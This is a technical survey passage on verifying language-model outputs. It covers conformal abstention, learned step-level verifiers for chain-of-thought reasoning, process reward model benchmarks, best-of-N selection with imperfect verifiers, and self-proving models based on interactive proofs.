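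This guarantee assumes that future inputs are exchangeable with the labelled ones, so every new situation requires a new batch of labels. Those labels should come from a random sample of actual inputs. If a company labels only the cases that customers complain about, the calibration set no longer represents the inputs the system will receive. The system also needs a way to detect when the situation has changed. In one set of tests, a check on how often the model chose each option caught between 95% and 99% of changes in the frequencies of the correct options. Checks on confidence and on the meaning of the inputs missed these changes.

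Saeed and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models under shifts for which they had no labels, where no guarantee applies. They ran 27 tests on each model with a target error rate of 10%. One method answered only when an ordinary conformal set contained a single option. Its error rate among answered inputs averaged 24.5% for the smaller model and 12.1% for the larger, and exceeded the target in 14 and 9 tests respectively. Part of the excess arises because conformal sets bound how often the set omits the correct option across all inputs, not the error rate among answered inputs. Another method used a learned uncertainty score with a threshold certified on the error rate among answered inputs. It exceeded the target in 5 tests for the smaller model and 3 for the larger, but it answered fewer inputs. It answered 38% with the smaller model and 56% with the larger, compared with 54% and 74% for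 the conformal method.

Abstention works only if the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On two of the unfamiliar tasks, sorting bank customers' messages and classifying financial news, the smaller model was wrong on 30% to 60% of the decisions in its most confident 5%. No threshold would have let it answer many inputs from these tasks with an error rate of 10%.

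## Learning a verifier for step-by-step reasoning

The filters in the previous section cannot distinguish a model's confident errors from its correct answers. Another approach is to train a second program, a verifier, to check the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The verifier takes the problem and the reasoning trace as input, then accepts the trace or identifies its first faulty step. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study how many labelled examples it takes to learn such a verifier.

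A verifier is a function h that receives a problem and the first ℓ steps of a trace, and outputs YES if step ℓ follows from the problem and the steps before it. To check a whole trace, h runs on the first step, then on the first two, and so on until it outputs NO. Suppose the problem is to solve √(y − 1) = 4, and the trace reads "y − 1 = 16", "so y = 15", "so y is odd". The verifier should output YES on the first step and NO on the second. Its output on the third step doesn't matter, although that step follows from the second and happens to be true. As *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains, steps after an error inherit it, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct.

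The theory assumes that an expert can check each step using only the problem and the preceding steps, and that the expert's labels are correct. It also assumes that the class H of candidate verifiers contains one that always agrees with the expert. A trace whose steps are all valid but make no progress toward a solution passes the check, unless the expert also requires progress.

### Traces from a fixed distribution

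In the simplest setting, the learner receives traces drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Each label gives the position of the first faulty step or confirms that there is none. The learner outputs any verifier in H that agrees with all the labels. A verifier that errs on more than a fraction ε of traces agrees with m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. With

m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln 1/δ)

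traces, the chance that any such verifier survives is therefore at most δ. For 1,024 candidates, with ε and δ at 0.05, 199 traces are enough. For infinite classes, the number grows linearly with the VC dimension, multiplied by the logarithm of the maximum trace length. The logarithm appears because the verifier makes a separate decision on each step.

This guarantee fails once the generator, the model that writes the traces, responds to the verifier. If the verifier rejects the fifth step, the generator may rewrite that step and try again until the verifier accepts. The verifier's feedback thus shifts the traces away from the original distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem for reward models, which predict how people would rate a response. Accurate predictions on the training distribution do not guarantee good results on responses from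 a model optimised against those predictions.

### Verifiers that accept no faulty trace

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a "trustable" verifier, which must reject every faulty trace on most problems. The problems come from a fixed distribution, but the traces can come from any generator. For each training problem, a gold-standard reasoner supplies all the correct traces, and Balcan and colleagues assume there are few of these. Any faulty trace departs from the correct ones at some step, so the learner only needs a verifier that rejects every possible first departure. The formula above then gives the number of training problems instead of traces, and 199 problems are again enough for 1,024 candidate verifiers.

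Such a verifier rejects a valid proof if the gold standard omits it. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token steps, so the number of possible departures is also enormous. The bound for infinite classes includes only the logarithm of this number, but nobody could test a candidate verifier on every departure. And if each problem has a single correct trace, anyone could solve a problem by trying possible steps until the verifier accepts one. Learning to verify in this sense requires as many examples as learning to generate.

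Many problems have too many correct traces to list, so the learner may instead see one random correct trace per problem. It can then use the rule of accepting a new trace only if every verifier consistent with the examples accepts it. This rule never accepts a faulty trace, because the correct verifier is always among those consistent with the examples, but it may need far more data than a learner that sees every correct trace. To accept at least 95% of the correct traces on 95% of problems, with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 285,000 examples for 1,024 candidate verifiers.

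For some classes, the number of examples needed must grow in proportion to |H|. Suppose all traces are divided into 1,024 groups, one of which is faulty, and each candidate verifier rejects a different group. A correct trace then rules out only the candidate that rejects its group. After 256 examples, at least 768 groups remain unseen, and a verifier that accepts half of the correct traces must accept some from at least 256 of these groups. Each unseen group is equally likely to be the faulty one, so the verifier accepts some faulty trace with probability at least 1/3. This happens because the learner sees only correct examples, as in the detection game of Karbasi and colleagues.

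Other classes are much easier to learn. Suppose a trace is valid if it uses only permitted axioms, and the permitted axioms are an unknown subset of a list of ten. There are again 1,024 candidates, one for each subset. The learner can permit exactly the axioms that appear in the correct traces it is given. The number of examples it needs then grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of subsets.

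### Learning while the generator adapts

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of a fixed distribution in *Verify to Amplify*. Traces arrive one at a time, and each may depend on the verifier's earlier answers. The verifier accepts the trace or names the first faulty step, and an expert then reveals the correct verdict. The verifier makes a soundness error if it misses the fault or names too late a step, and a completeness error if it names too early a step. The paper bounds the total number of errors over a sequence of any length.

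With 1,024 candidates, two simple rules give very different results.

- **Majority vote.** The learner accepts a step if most of the remaining candidates accept it. After an error, it discards every candidate that was wrong, which is at least half of them. The correct verifier always remains, so the learner makes at most 10 errors, of either kind.
- **Unanimity.** The learner accepts a step only if all the remaining candidates accept it. It never makes a soundness error, but each completeness error may remove only one candidate, so it can make up to 1,023 of them.

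The unanimity rule, under which the learner accepts a trace only if every remaining candidate verifier accepts it, does worst when each candidate rejects exactly one trace and no two reject the same one. The learner can then reject one correct trace after another, because some remaining candidate rejects each of them. If the learner is allowed one soundness error, it can accept every trace until the expert reports a fault, which identifies the correct verifier. With 1,024 candidates, this reduces the maximum number of errors from 1,023 to 1.

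For an arbitrary class of 1,024 candidates, the benefit is smaller but still large. The table shows the maximum number of errors the best learner makes when it must stay within a given soundness budget.

| Soundness errors allowed | Maximum errors of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 |

These figures come from a game against an adversary. At each turn, the adversary shows the learner a prefix (the opening steps of a trace) whose last step the remaining candidates disagree on. The learner accepts or rejects that step, and the adversary then makes the opposite answer the true label. Accepting is therefore a soundness error and leaves only the candidates that reject the step, while rejecting is a completeness error and leaves only those that accept it. The possible games form a binary tree. The soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension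 for a budget of k soundness errors is the largest m for which some tree forces at least m errors on every path with at most k soundness errors.

Each ending of the game requires a different candidate, and such a tree has at least C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) endings, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m, so this sum cannot exceed |H|. For k = 1 and |H| = 1,024, m can be at most 44, because the sum is 991 for m = 44 and 1,036 for m = 45.

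Balcan and colleagues prove that the dimension equals the smallest total number of errors that any deterministic learner can guarantee within the budget. The optimal learner computes the dimension of the class that would remain after each possible error and gives the answer with the better worst case. This may take too much computation for realistic classes, and finding efficient algorithms is an open problem.

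In the game, only the last step of a prefix is in doubt, whereas the original task is to find the first fault in a complete trace. The two tasks have the same error bounds. A prefix checker can handle a complete trace by checking each step in order until it rejects one, and any error on the trace then corresponds to one error of the same kind on a prefix. Conversely, a learner can turn a prefix into a complete trace by adding steps that every candidate rejects, such as gibberish. If the full-trace verifier places the first fault in the added steps, it has accepted the prefix.

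How much a soundness budget helps depends on the class. In a river-crossing puzzle with unknown rules, a learner can accept only moves that it knows to be legal. It learns another legal move from each completeness error, and is already optimal without making any soundness errors. In a class built from subspaces of d-dimensional space, no finite bound exists until the budget reaches d − 1. A developer may prefer to set penalties for the two kinds of error instead of a budget. If each of 1,024 candidates rejects a single trace, unanimity has the lower worst-case penalty only when the penalty for a soundness error is more than 1,023 times that for a completeness error.

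### From a weak generator to a strong one

A generator is α-good on a problem if, after any correct partial trace, it has at least an α chance of proposing a correct next step. If α is 20% and a trace has ten steps, the generator may write a fully correct trace only once in about ten million attempts. With a perfect verifier, it can retry each step until the verifier accepts, up to a limit of (1/α) ln(L/δ) tries per step, where L is the number of steps and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For ten steps and δ = 1%, the limit is 35 tries per step, and the generator completes a correct trace more than 99% of the time.

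A learned verifier makes errors, so the theorem has to relate the learner's errors to those of the whole system.

1. For each training problem, the generator and the current verifier build a trace together. The expert checks the verifier's decisions, and the learner updates the verifier after an error.
2. Each update produces another version of the verifier. The developer tests all the versions on new problems and keeps one with low rates of both kinds of error.
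3. In use, the generator and this verifier work without the expert. If the verifier rejects every try at some step, the system abstains.

Let M_s and M_c be the maximum numbers of soundness and completeness errors the learner can make, and let γ be the share of problems on which the generator is α-good. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system gives an incorrect trace on at most a fraction ε_s = ε · M_s/(M_s + M_c) of problems. It abstains on at most a fraction (1 − γ) + ε_s + ε_c + δ of problems, where ε_c = ε · M_c/(M_s + M_c).

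Suppose there are 1,024 candidate verifiers, and the targets are an ε_s of at most 0.1% and an ε_c of at most 4.4%, with δ at 1%. A learner with a soundness budget of 1 has M_s = 1 and M_c = 44, and the theorem requires about 8,000 problems in the first step. Majority vote, with both bounds at 10, requires about 80,000. Unanimity requires about 186,000, though it would never produce an incorrect trace. A small bound on soundness errors is therefore more useful here than a small bound on total errors. As with conformal abstention, the 0.1% is a share of all problems, not of the answers given.

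The theorem also covers several generators, as long as at every point at least one of them has an α chance of producing a correct step. One might be good at calculus, for instance, and another at induction. Even then, the condition on α is demanding because it has to hold after every correct partial trace, so a step that counts as correct can never lead to a dead end. The expert must therefore reject valid steps that make no progress, which for an unsolved problem could require knowing the solution.

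### Training on recordings

Balcan and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning, a simpler method that trains a verifier on recordings of the generator working with the expert, can give much worse results. The expert never rejects a correct step, so the recordings do not show what the generator does after such a rejection. In their example, after a correct step is rejected, the generator proposes one particular faulty step half the time, and that step almost never appears in the recordings. A verifier that accepts most unfamiliar steps will probably accept this one too, and a verifier that rejects most of them will reject many correct steps.

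With m recordings and a VC dimension of d, the cloned verifier makes either completeness errors at a constant rate or soundness errors at a rate proportional to d/m. Interactive training reduces the soundness error rate to about 1/m, with a completeness error rate of about d/m. For d = 100 and m = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the soundness error rates are 1% for the cloned verifier and 0.01% for the interactively trained one. The generator in the proof is artificial, so the theorem shows that the gap can occur but does not show how large it is for real models. Still, a language model might well abandon a correct step after criticism and try something worse.

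If a dataset lists every correct trace for each training problem, a program can replace the live expert in interactive training. It can label any prefix by checking whether one of those traces begins with it.

### How well trained verifiers find errors

The best-known learned verifiers of this kind are process reward models, which are language models trained to score each step of a trace. ProcessBench, a standard test for them, contains mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the test's F1 score as the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at locating the first error in faulty traces and its accuracy at recognising correct traces. A verifier that accepts every trace scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its F1 is zero.

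*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares many of these models and introduces a new one, also called GPRM. The first two columns of figures below are for Omni-MATH, the part of ProcessBench with olympiad-level problems. The last column is the average F1 over all four parts.

| Model | First error located | Correct trace accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
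| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 29.8% | 86.1% | 56.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | 68.8% | 79.7% | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

The best result is from o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that OpenAI did not build as a verifier. None of the models is close to perfect. This doesn't prove that their classes lack a correct verifier, because too little training data or wrong labels would also cause errors. But the assumption that a class contains a correct verifier matters a great deal, because if every candidate accepts the same faulty trace, requiring them to be unanimous won't prevent the error. The 2025 paper by Balcan and colleagues also covers classes without a correct verifier, where the learner only has to come within ε of the best candidate. For 1,024 candidates and ε and δ at 0.05, its proof requires about 8,500 traces instead of 199, and the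 best candidate may still be poor.

A verifier that scores well on one benchmark can score much lower on harder problems. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, and had mathematicians label all 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on this set. Part of the drop may come from a stricter standard, which also required each step to be sufficiently justified. On the same set, GPT-5 scored 69.7, or 75.7 when it had to label every step.

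The weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step, so most of their errors were accepting invalid steps, which is more dangerous than rejecting valid ones. One open model accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only a single input, and a case analysis that omitted a case. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) likewise found that formal-sounding pseudoproofs could easily deceive language models. The paper's step-by-step checker also made completeness errors, failing to verify three valid proofs in a collection of 21 valid and invalid ones.

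Labelling steps correctly takes a long time. Labelling Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step including review. At that rate, labelling one ten-step trace for each of the 8,000 training problems in the earlier example would take more than 20,000 hours. Many developers therefore generate labels automatically. A common method has a model complete the solution several times from a given step and scores the step by how often the final answer is right. A faulty step can still score well, because completions from it sometimes reach the right answer. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a model trained on such labels had an average F1 of only 27.7 on ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low F1 for a model trained on automatic labels, and concludes that step annotations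 remain particularly important for this task.

In the online theory, a single wrong label can permanently eliminate the correct verifier, because both majority vote and unanimity discard every candidate that disagrees with the expert. Balcan and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open problem.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) reduces the number of labels instead. Its system chooses among several cheap verifiers, which score whole responses, and consults the expert when the chosen verifier's score is in the middle range. It also checks a small random share of the confident decisions. If the target is to accept at most 5% of incorrect responses, the system raises the acceptance threshold each time the verifier accepts an incorrect response and lowers it by one-nineteenth as much each time the verifier doesn't accept one,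 so the changes balance when 5% are accepted. The resulting bounds on false acceptances and false rejections hold for any sequence of responses, but they still assume that the expert is right.

The results on local checks are mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that without access to later steps, a verifier located the first error in 49.2% of cases and named the wrong step in 37.6%. With the later steps, it named the wrong step in only 15.7%. They attribute much of the improvement to exploratory steps that look like mistakes until later reasoning uses them. In a separate comparison, removing the later steps lowered GPRM's F1 on ProcessBench from 72.3 to 56.3. However, GenPRM-7B judges each step without the later ones and has the same average F1 as the final 4-billion-parameter version of GPRM. Later steps help some verifiers, but these results don't show that local checks are insufficient.

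All these tests use fixed collections of traces. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that they do not cover traces constructed to get a high score from a particular verifier. Guided search is closer to the setting of the amplification theorem, because the verifier's choices determine which steps the generator sees next. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct propose eight candidates for each step and kept the one that the verifier rated highest. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% for a single unaided attempt to 55.0% with GPRM. With ReasonEval-7B, one of the weaker verifiers, accuracy was 40.4%, so the search brought no improvement.

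## Choosing among many answers with an imperfect verifier

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a developer can draw several and use a verifier to choose one. One procedure draws answers one at a time and returns the first that the verifier accepts. Another, best-of-N, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest verifier score. Both depend on coverage, the probability that at least one of the N answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 10%, this is 65% with ten answers and 99.5% with fifty. But the user receives only one answer, and an imperfect verifier can select a wrong one even when a correct one is available.

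### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Each draw then has three possible outcomes:

- the answer is correct and the verifier accepts it, with probability pt;
- the answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f;
- the verifier rejects the answer, and the procedure draws again under the same conditions.

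An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability pt/(pt + (1 − p)f), however many draws it took. Let A = pt + (1 − p)f be the chance that the verifier accepts a given draw. If the procedure stops after N draws, it returns a correct answer with probability

pt/A · (1 − (1 − A)^N),

as Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* More draws raise the second factor towards 1 and leave the first unchanged.

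When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by t/f, which is 18 for t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. If p = 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 18:9, so 67% of accepted answers are correct. If p = 1%, they rise from 1:99 to 18:99, so only 15% are correct. To reach 95% at p = 1% with the same t, the verifier could accept only about one in 2,000 wrong answers.

The formula assumes that the draws for a given question are independent, with the same p, t and f each time. This assumption fails when a model sees its earlier attempts before it tries again. The formula also applies to one question at a time, and putting averages over many questions into it can give a badly wrong result. Suppose p is 20% on half of the questions and zero on the rest. The average is 10%, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 67%. The actual ceilings are 82% and zero, so only 41% of the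 returned answers are correct.

### Where to set the threshold

Most learned verifiers output a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots t against f as this threshold moves. The ceiling depends on the ratio t/f, which usually rises as the threshold becomes stricter. But a stricter threshold rejects more correct answers, so it takes more draws to get an accepted answer. The table shows the chance of returning a correct answer when p is 1%, for two points on an invented ROC curve.

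| Threshold | t | f | Up to 10 draws | Up to 100 draws | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 5% | 7% | 15% | 15% |
| Strict | 30% | 0.5% | 3% | 21% | 38% |

Iyengar found the same pattern in public data from a software-engineering agent, where the verifier was a language model that scored the agent's code changes. With a single attempt, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again when the verifier rejected a correct change. It was best to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

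*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on how far the procedure may depart from the model's own distribution of answers. The probability that the procedure returns an answer, divided by the probability that the model writes it, may not exceed a number β on average over the returned answers. A procedure that is always correct makes correct answers 1/p times as likely, so for p = 10% it needs a β of at least 10. To stay within a lower limit, the paper's sampling method sometimes returns an answer that the verifier rejected. For p = 10%, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the paper's formulas give the following:

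| Limit β | Best accuracy the limit permits | Accuracy with this verifier | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 32% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 70% | 55% | 6.1 |
| 10 or more | 100% | 67% | 7.4 |

The gap between the two accuracy columns grows with β at first, in what the paper calls the transport regime. Once β exceeds both 1/p and 1/A, the gap stays at (1 − p)(1 − pJ/A), where J = t − f is Youden's index, a common summary of a yes/no test. In this example the gap stays at one third, the difference between 100% and the 67% ceiling. Between the two regimes, the gap can shrink if the verifier accepts fewer answers than are correct. Experiments with Qwen3 models followed the predicted curves. The theory assumes that the developer knows A, but in practice it has to be estimated.

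### Best-of-N and flawed scores

The accuracy of best-of-N can fall as N grows. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct and score 0.9. One answer in 1,000 is wrong but scores 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0. Best-of-N succeeds when the sample contains a correct answer and no high-scoring wrong one, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.899^N. This is 65% for N = 10 and peaks at 95% for N = 44. It then falls to 37% for N = 1,000 and below 1% for N = 5,000.

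AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the usual summary of a verifier's quality, but it would not reveal this problem. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 99.9% in this example, but for large N the result depends on the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, which is zero here.

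Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general bound. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score over the model's own answers, with scores between 0 and 1. Let C measure how rarely the model produces the answers it should give, which is 1/p if the aim is always to be correct. Up to constant factors, best-of-N falls short of that aim by at most

C · ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

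A larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, which reduces the first term, but it is also more likely to contain an answer with a badly inflated score, which increases the second. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows with √N, so a better proof could not remove the second term.

Their remedy picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, instead of always returning the top-scoring one. With a cut-off of zero, it would return the high-scoring wrong answer in the example only about 1% of the time, however large N is. Its shortfall is guaranteed to be at most of order ε√C, which is the best any method can achieve in general and does not grow with N. The developer still has to tune how strongly the method favours high scores, and the ideal setting depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

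The experiments show a clear benefit only when the score is poor. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 answers per question from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. One theoretical reason for the limited benefit is that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

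### Unit tests as verifiers

Unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and check the outputs, are an older kind of imperfect verifier. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs that passed the original tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then checked them with much larger test suites. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. For some of these models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could bring them up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

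Stroebl and colleagues also scored each correct program as 1 and applied a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models compared, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to harder tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

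Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval data and found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests, rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the 2024 result, which concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong. As an illustration, suppose that all correct programs pass (t = 1) and that the share of programs that are correct, p, is 20% for the weak model and 90% for the strong one. Then 5.7% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3.3% of the strong model's. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a fixed set of tests catches a smaller share of them. A value of f measured on one generator is therefore not a reliable estimate for another.

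### Dividing computation between sampling and verifying

Developers with a fixed budget can spend it on more answers, a better generator or more verification. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that verifiers that only output a score are more practical under realistic budgets than verifiers that write out their reasoning.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, chooses a plan using a small labelled pilot. It draws about 32 answers per question on half of a benchmark's questions, estimates how p, t and f vary between questions, and then computes the expected success of every available plan. On the other half of the questions, its choice came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, across mathematics, science, programming and software-engineering tasks. Every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short of the best plan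 on at least one task.

Some of the planner's large margins are due more to weaknesses in the rule it was compared with than to the planner itself. "Always use the strongest model" scored 12 points lower on MATH, largely because small budgets did not cover even one answer from that model, so the rule submitted nothing. On programming problems with real tests, the same rule was not significantly worse than SPLIT. The MATH result also used a simulated verifier.

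The value of extra verification depended on the task. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 points when the system had 64 answers to choose from. On MATH-500 they made almost no difference, because many wrong answers there were accepted by most of the judges.

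A budget can also cover many questions at once. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) points out that the (k + 1)-th attempt at a question adds p(1 − p)^k to the expected number solved, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), so after 15 attempts the most valuable question to try again is one with a p of about 6%. At least 13 of the 221 papers in Bae's survey give the hardest questions the most attempts. On workloads that a model mostly failed, the best such rule captured at most 13% of the available gain, even when it was given the true p of every question.

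Bae's method nearly doubled the share of MATH problems that the small model Pythia-1.4B solved, from 14% to 27%, at an average of 16 attempts per problem. It used a perfect verifier and a related model's past results on the same questions. In a separate set of runs, verifier errors cut the gain from 11.1 points with no errors to 6.7 at f = 2% and 0.6 at f = 5%. At f = 5%, the verifier has a 56% chance of accepting a wrong answer within sixteen attempts at an impossible question. If it does, the system stops working on that question. Few learned verifiers were accurate enough. On GPQA questions that the generator solved less than 20% of the time, nine reward models had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5.

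### Certifying accuracy at every sample count

Developers often choose the number of answers, N, by plotting accuracy against N and picking a good point. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for that point is too optimistic, because the developer chose it after seeing all the others. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) compute a band that contains the whole curve with 95% probability, so it remains valid whichever point the developer picks.

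A standard design needs 192,000 answers to certify the curve to within about 3 percentage points for 100 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and every N from 1 to 64. Sarkar and Baichoo's audit needed 79,133. Much of the variation in a random sample of questions comes from some questions being harder than others. Their audit removes this source of variation by visiting every question equally often. On each visit it draws two separate sequences of answers, and the disagreement between them shows how much the result varies within a question.

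Some of the sampling is unavoidable because an audit has to draw enough answers to rule out rare high-scoring ones like the one in the best-of-N example. In this study, a wrong answer that appeared once in about 680 draws and outscored everything else could move accuracy at N = 64 by more than the width of the band. Sarkar and Baichoo tested their audit 3,255 times on stored answers with known curves, and the band contained the curve every time. The guarantee covers only the benchmark's fixed list of questions. For new questions from the same source, the number of answers must grow with K/ε² instead of K/ε, where K is the largest N and ε is the margin of error.

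### Correlated errors and what to measure

The ceiling formula needs only three numbers, but a deployer has to know how they vary together. The main quantities to measure are:

- the spread of p across questions, using several answers to each;
- t and f at the chosen threshold, separately for easy and hard questions, using answers from the generator that users will get;
- how often several verifiers, or repeated calls to one, accept the same wrong answer;
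- for best-of-N, the share of correct answers among the highest-scoring ones.

Showing that f is small takes many labels. By the rule of three, a bound of 0.05% requires about 6,000 independently drawn wrong answers, all of which the verifier rejects.

An average f is misleading when the verifier accepts a mistake that the generator often makes. Suppose f is 5% on average, but on one question 60% of the generator's answers make the same mistake and the verifier always accepts it. If p is 10%, t is 0.9, and the verifier rejects every other wrong answer, an accepted answer is correct with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.6), or 13%, rather than the 67% that the average f implies. Drawing more answers does not raise this probability, because the generator keeps making the same mistake.

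Adding a second verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. For p = 1%, requiring two independent verifiers to accept, each with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, would raise the ceiling from 15% to 77%. If the second always agreed with the first, the ceiling would stay at 15%. The errors of real judges partly overlap. In Iyengar's MATH-500 data, a judge accepted a wrong answer about half the time. If eight judges erred independently at that rate, at least six would accept the same wrong answer in about 15% of cases, but this happened for a third of wrong answers.

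Different generators also tend to fail on the same problems. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two models would have added about 5 points, but it added only 1.6.

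## Answers and test results that come with proofs

The unit tests and learned verifiers in the previous section accept some wrong answers, and the share they accept depends on the question and the model that wrote the answer. For some tasks, a programmer can write a verifier that accepts a wrong answer with at most a small, known probability, whatever the question or model. The model must supply a proof with its answer, and the verifier checks the proof instead of working out the answer. The theory behind such checks dates from 1985, when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs.

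### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is an exchange between an untrusted prover, which may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, which has limited computing power and makes random choices. A standard example is deciding whether two networks of points and lines match, meaning that renaming the points of one turns it into the other. The prover can show that they match by supplying the renaming. To show that they do not match, the prover repeats the following exchange with the verifier.

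1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles the names of its points and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover replies with the network it thinks the verifier picked.

If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power is always right. If they match, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so any prover is right only half the time. A false claim survives 20 rounds with probability 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. The verifier only has to shuffle names, but it must keep its choices secret, because a prover with access to them could pass every round.

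Paradise (2026) explains in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, that every yes/no question a computer can settle with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier. One such question is which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. However, an honest prover may need an impractical amount of computation, and this theorem covers only questions with an exact definition of a correct answer.

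### Models that prove their own answers

A Self-Proving model is a language model that proves its own answers to a verifier. If the verifier accepts the model's answers with probability at least β on average, and any wrong answer with probability at most s, the model answers at least a fraction β − s of questions correctly.

Amit and colleagues use the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers as their example. The GCD of 212 and 159 is 53. The proof is a pair of whole numbers called Bézout coefficients, here 1 and −1, and the verifier makes two checks:

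- the coefficients produce the answer: 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53;
- the answer divides both numbers: 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.

The GCD divides every sum of multiples of the two numbers, so an answer that passes the first check is a multiple of the GCD and therefore at least as large. An answer that passes the second check is a common divisor, so it is no larger than the GCD. Only the GCD can pass both checks, so the soundness error s is zero. For 212 and 159, a model that claims 106 can pass the first check with the coefficients 2 and −2, but it fails the second because 106 does not divide 159. The answer 1 passes the second check but fails the first, because every combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The verifier needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, while the model has to find the coefficients, which are often less obvious than those for 212 and 159.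 For 46 and 39, whose GCD is 1, they are −11 and 13.

Amit and colleagues train models to write these proofs in two ways. In Transcript Learning, an honest prover (here the extended Euclidean algorithm) solves many problems, and the developer records each problem, answer and proof. The model learns to continue "212, 159" with "53, 1, −1", as it would any other text. Training raises the probability that the model reproduces the recorded proof. The probability that the model's proof is accepted is at least as high, because other proofs may also be valid, such as the one with coefficients −2 and 3 for 212 and 159.

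In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model writes an answer and a proof, the developer runs the verifier on them, and the model trains only on the attempts that the verifier accepts. RLVF needs no recorded proofs, and any valid proof counts, but the model must already be able to prove some answers. If it succeeded once in a million attempts, only about one in 500 batches of 2,048 attempts would contain an accepted proof. The developer can therefore start with Transcript Learning and continue with RLVF.

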